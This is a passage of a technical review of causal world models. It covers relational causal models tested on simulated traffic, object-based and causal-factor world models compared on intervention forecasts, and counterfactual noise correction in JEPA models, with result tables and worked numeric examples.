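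Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that for any set of recorded scenes and any new combination of objects, at least two relational models agree on everything observed in the recorded scenes but disagree on what one would observe in the new combination. Without further assumptions, then, even plain prediction has no unique answer here, whereas the causal hierarchy theorem concerned only interventions and counterfactuals.

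They also prove that observations of a scene don't determine the effects of interventions in the same scene if some type of object or relation has at least two recorded attributes. This doesn't follow directly from the hierarchy theorem, because the proof of that theorem can choose a separate function for each variable in the rival model. A rival relational model has to use the same functions and noise distributions for all objects of a type, which leaves fewer models to choose from.

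The remedy is again a causal graph, but over types of object instead of individual variables. In the queue, an arrow would run from one car's speed to another's only if the second car is directly behind the first. This assumes that drivers don't react to how many cars are ahead. Ejaz and Bareinboim show that, given such a graph, an attribute's conditional probability in one scene carries over to an object in another scene under two conditions. The attribute must not share a hidden common cause with any other attribute, and the recorded scene must contain an object whose related objects cover the same range of possibilities.

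The second condition fails if two lanes merge and a driver has two cars directly ahead, one at 30 km/h and the other at 60. The two-car records don't show whether the driver would match the slower car's speed or the average of 45 km/h. An assumption in the graph that only the slowest car ahead matters can settle this, but someone has to know that the assumption is true.

Data about relations don't remove hidden common causes either. Suppose all drivers prefer 80 km/h on clear days and 50 in fog, and half of all days are foggy. Whenever the front car drives at 80 in the log, the rear car does too. If someone made the front car drive at 80 every day, the rear car would still drive at 50 in fog, and so average 65. Ejaz and Bareinboim's neural method assumes that no hidden cause affects more than one object, so it would apply here only if the data included the fog.

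### Tests on simulated traffic

The neural version has one network per attribute, which all objects of the same type share. Ejaz and Bareinboim simulated three small traffic scenes, with 10,000 observations of each, and trained models on one scene or a pair of them. The models then had to estimate the probability that a given car brakes if someone sets all its signals to "walk" and makes all pedestrians in its path cross. The comparison included three neural causal models without shared rules:

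- One learned from a table of every combination of a signal, a pedestrian and a car, ignoring relations.
- One learned from a table of only those combinations in which the three are related.
- One had the structure of the target scene and learned from data on that scene, which made it the standard to match.

Wherever the data and the graph determined the answer, the relational model beat both table-based models, even when only the table-based models had data from the target scene. Its error was often less than a tenth of theirs, and it often matched the model built for the target scene. As the theory predicts, it did markedly worse for cars with two signals after training on a scene where no car had more than one. Training on two complementary scenes fixed this.

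The table-based models were weak baselines, because a table of separate combinations doesn't record how many pedestrians are in front of the same car. The comparison with an ordinary neural causal model built for the target scene is more informative. That model was about as accurate once it had the right structure and data from the scene, so the relational model's advantage was that it didn't need that data. The relational model also had the correct graph, which a model of real traffic might not have.

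In a second experiment, the training scene had two cars, one behind the other, and the new scene had three. Each car had two attributes, X and Y, that shared a hidden cause. Ejaz and Bareinboim applied Xia and colleagues' test, which compares the lowest and highest causal answers that fit the data. The gap between the two answers shrank to almost zero for the effect of one car's X on another car's Y, even though the car in question had more cars behind it than any car in training. The gap stayed large for the effect of a car's X on its own Y, which the hidden cause confounds.

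### Splitting a model's state into objects

In these experiments, the data listed the objects and their relations, but a world model, which predicts how an environment will change, often has only images. Its state can be a single list of numbers for the whole scene or a separate list for each object. Kim (2026) argues in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that separate lists suit physical scenes because objects persist, interact locally and can change one at a time. With a single list, it is harder to change or inspect one object.

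The difficulty of using data about objects depends on the scene. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the number of possible interactions grows with the square of the number of objects. Ten objects form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The scene also has to divide cleanly into objects. Kim mentions clutter, soft objects and fluids as cases where this may fail. A river in flood would be an example.

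One way to reduce the number of links between objects is to connect them only while they interact. *Causal Process Models* (Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three billiard balls. A fixed causal graph has to connect every pair, since any two balls might collide. The paper's network builds a new graph at each step. If ball 1 is about to hit ball 2, a component trained by reinforcement learning connects both to a "force", and another component determines whether the force affects one ball or both. Ball 3 depends only on its own past. The design resembles a transformer with all-or-nothing links in place of attention. Unlike a transformer, whose attention weights can't all be zero, this network can leave a ball with no links to others.

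Such a network can respond when an intervention changes which objects interact. If a player strikes ball 1 at a different angle, it may miss ball 2 and hit ball 3. The network updates its links from that moment on, replacing the old collision in the graph with the new one. *WhatIf* (2026), a world model for robotic manipulation, also recomputes the links between objects at every step.

Orujlu and colleagues tested their network in a simulated world where heavier objects can push lighter ones. After training on single steps, it generally predicted the scene ten steps ahead better than ten other models, including a transformer and several graph networks, and its advantage grew as the predictions extended further ahead. It was also more useful for planning where to push an object. The pushes are interventions, so this is evidence about interventional forecasts. But several of the other models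 also kept objects separate, so the results are stronger evidence about sparse links than about splitting the state. Orujlu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one environment, with one type of force that acts between two objects at a time.

*Causal-JEPA* (2026) also uses separate objects, but in a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an encoded version of an observation instead of its pixels. Training masks, or hides, whole objects, and the network has to infer them from the others. The paper reports large gains on counterfactual questions about scenes. In planning, the model did about as well as models that divide the image into patches, with far fewer inputs. However, hiding an object from a network is different from removing it from the scene. A network could infer a hidden car's speed from other cars because fog slows them all. The paper didn't compare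 the influences the model learned with known causal graphs. *Do-JEPA* (2026), which replaces masking with interventions, doesn't recover causal variables or graphs from pixels either.

### Adding causal factors

A world model can also divide its state into causal factors. In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave eight world models a component that converts the model's state into factors connected by a learned causal graph, then converts the factors back. Four of the models had an undivided state, and four had a separate state for each object.

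Ding and colleagues tested the models by changing a variable in a simulator, such as the position of a planet, and computing what would happen next. Each model had to pick the correct outcome from a list. These are interventional forecasts, although the researchers call them counterfactual. The component raised the average share of correct choices from 12% to 24% in a simulation of three bodies under gravity. The averages rose much less in the other three environments: from 25% to 28% in Chemistry, from 45% to 48% with flat shapes, and from 26% to 27% with cubes.

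A further experiment suggests that the causal component deserves little of the credit. It used one of the object-based models in the gravity simulation:

| Version | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% |
| New training procedure, without the causal component | 27.7% |
| New training procedure, with the causal component | 31.0% |

The new procedure trains the model in three stages and includes longer rollouts, which the original models didn't get. It accounts for about 16 of the 20 points gained. The results are also sensitive to training settings, since the same model with the component scored only 15% in the main comparison, which used different settings.

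Even the best score in the gravity simulation, 41%, is less impressive than the improvement suggests. The models' average rankings imply that they nearly always ranked the correct outcome first or second, and choosing at random between their top two outcomes would have scored about 50%.

### The case for an undivided model

Kim proposes training undivided, object-based and causal models with the same amount of computation, then testing them on interventions that were absent from training. If the undivided models do as well as the others, Kim would consider the case for explicit objects and causal factors "overstated". Kim expects the undivided models to do worse when the interventions involve new objects or have delayed effects, but reports no experiment.

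None of the studies above included this test, but Ding and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. The table shows the best score among the four undivided models and the best among the four object-based ones.

| Environment | Undivided | Object-based | Undivided, causal component added | Object-based, causal component added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bodies | 10.5% | 22.5% | 41.0% | 41.0% |
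| Chemistry | 52.6% | 28.3% | 35.9% | 29.6% |
| Flat shapes | 65.8% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 68.5% |
| Cubes | 39.9% | 30.6% | 41.7% | 30.9% |

The object-based models had a clear lead only in the gravity simulation, and that lead disappeared with the new training and the causal component. The best undivided model was well ahead in Chemistry and with cubes. An undivided model without the causal component scored highest in Chemistry, and adding the component lowered its score by 17 points. These results count against a general advantage for objects under intervention. But each score comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not equalise computation between the designs. The tests also didn't add objects to a scene, where a shared rule should help most.

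*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) is the closest test with new combinations of objects, though it used questions about images rather than interventions. It found that object-based image encoders did better on the harder combinations, and generally when data or computation was limited. On easier combinations, ordinary encoders could match and sometimes overtake the object-based ones, but usually only with large, varied training data and more computation. If the same is true of interventions, the answer to Kim's question will depend on how much the new scenes differ from the old ones.

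For unit-level counterfactuals, an undivided state can be enough if the noise enters in a simple way. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), from November, uses JEPA models that don't split the scene into objects. Its main example is a boat in an unseen current. Let μ(z, a) be the model's prediction of the next state from state z and action a. After action a has led to the observed state z⁺, the estimate for another action a′ is

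z⁺ + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a)

This is the same noise abduction as in the equation y = βx + u, with the model's predictions in place of βx. If the model predicts 10 metres east on the heading taken and 4 on another, and the boat ends up 12 metres east, the inferred noise is 12 − 10 = 2 metres. The estimate for the other heading is then 4 + 2 = 6 metres east.

On four simulators, the predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes before the correction and 86–96% after it. The corrected predictions were also better than those of a program that had access to the simulator and its full state but not to which disturbance had occurred. Training used no counterfactual data. The paper proves that, in general, either such data or an assumption about how the noise works is necessary, as the two rivers illustrated. The assumption here is that the action and the disturbance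 push on the boat separately, so that over a short time their combined effect is close to the sum of their separate effects. The training data must also be free of hidden common causes of actions and outcomes, such as a current that the skipper feels and steers against.

The assumption about separate pushes fails for a worn motor. Suppose motors deliver 80% of the commanded force on average, but this one delivers 50%. A command of 10 then produces 5 instead of the predicted 8, an error of −3. For a command of 20, the correction adds that error to the predicted 16 and gives 13, but the true answer is 10. The assumption can also fail at contacts, such as when a robot arm hits a block under one command and just misses it under another. In tests where an arm pushed a block, applying the correction to the block's velocity made predictions worse than ignoring the outcome, even with exact forecasts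 for each action. Orujlu and colleagues designed their changing links for contacts like these, but they tested forecasts, not the reuse of noise from a past case.
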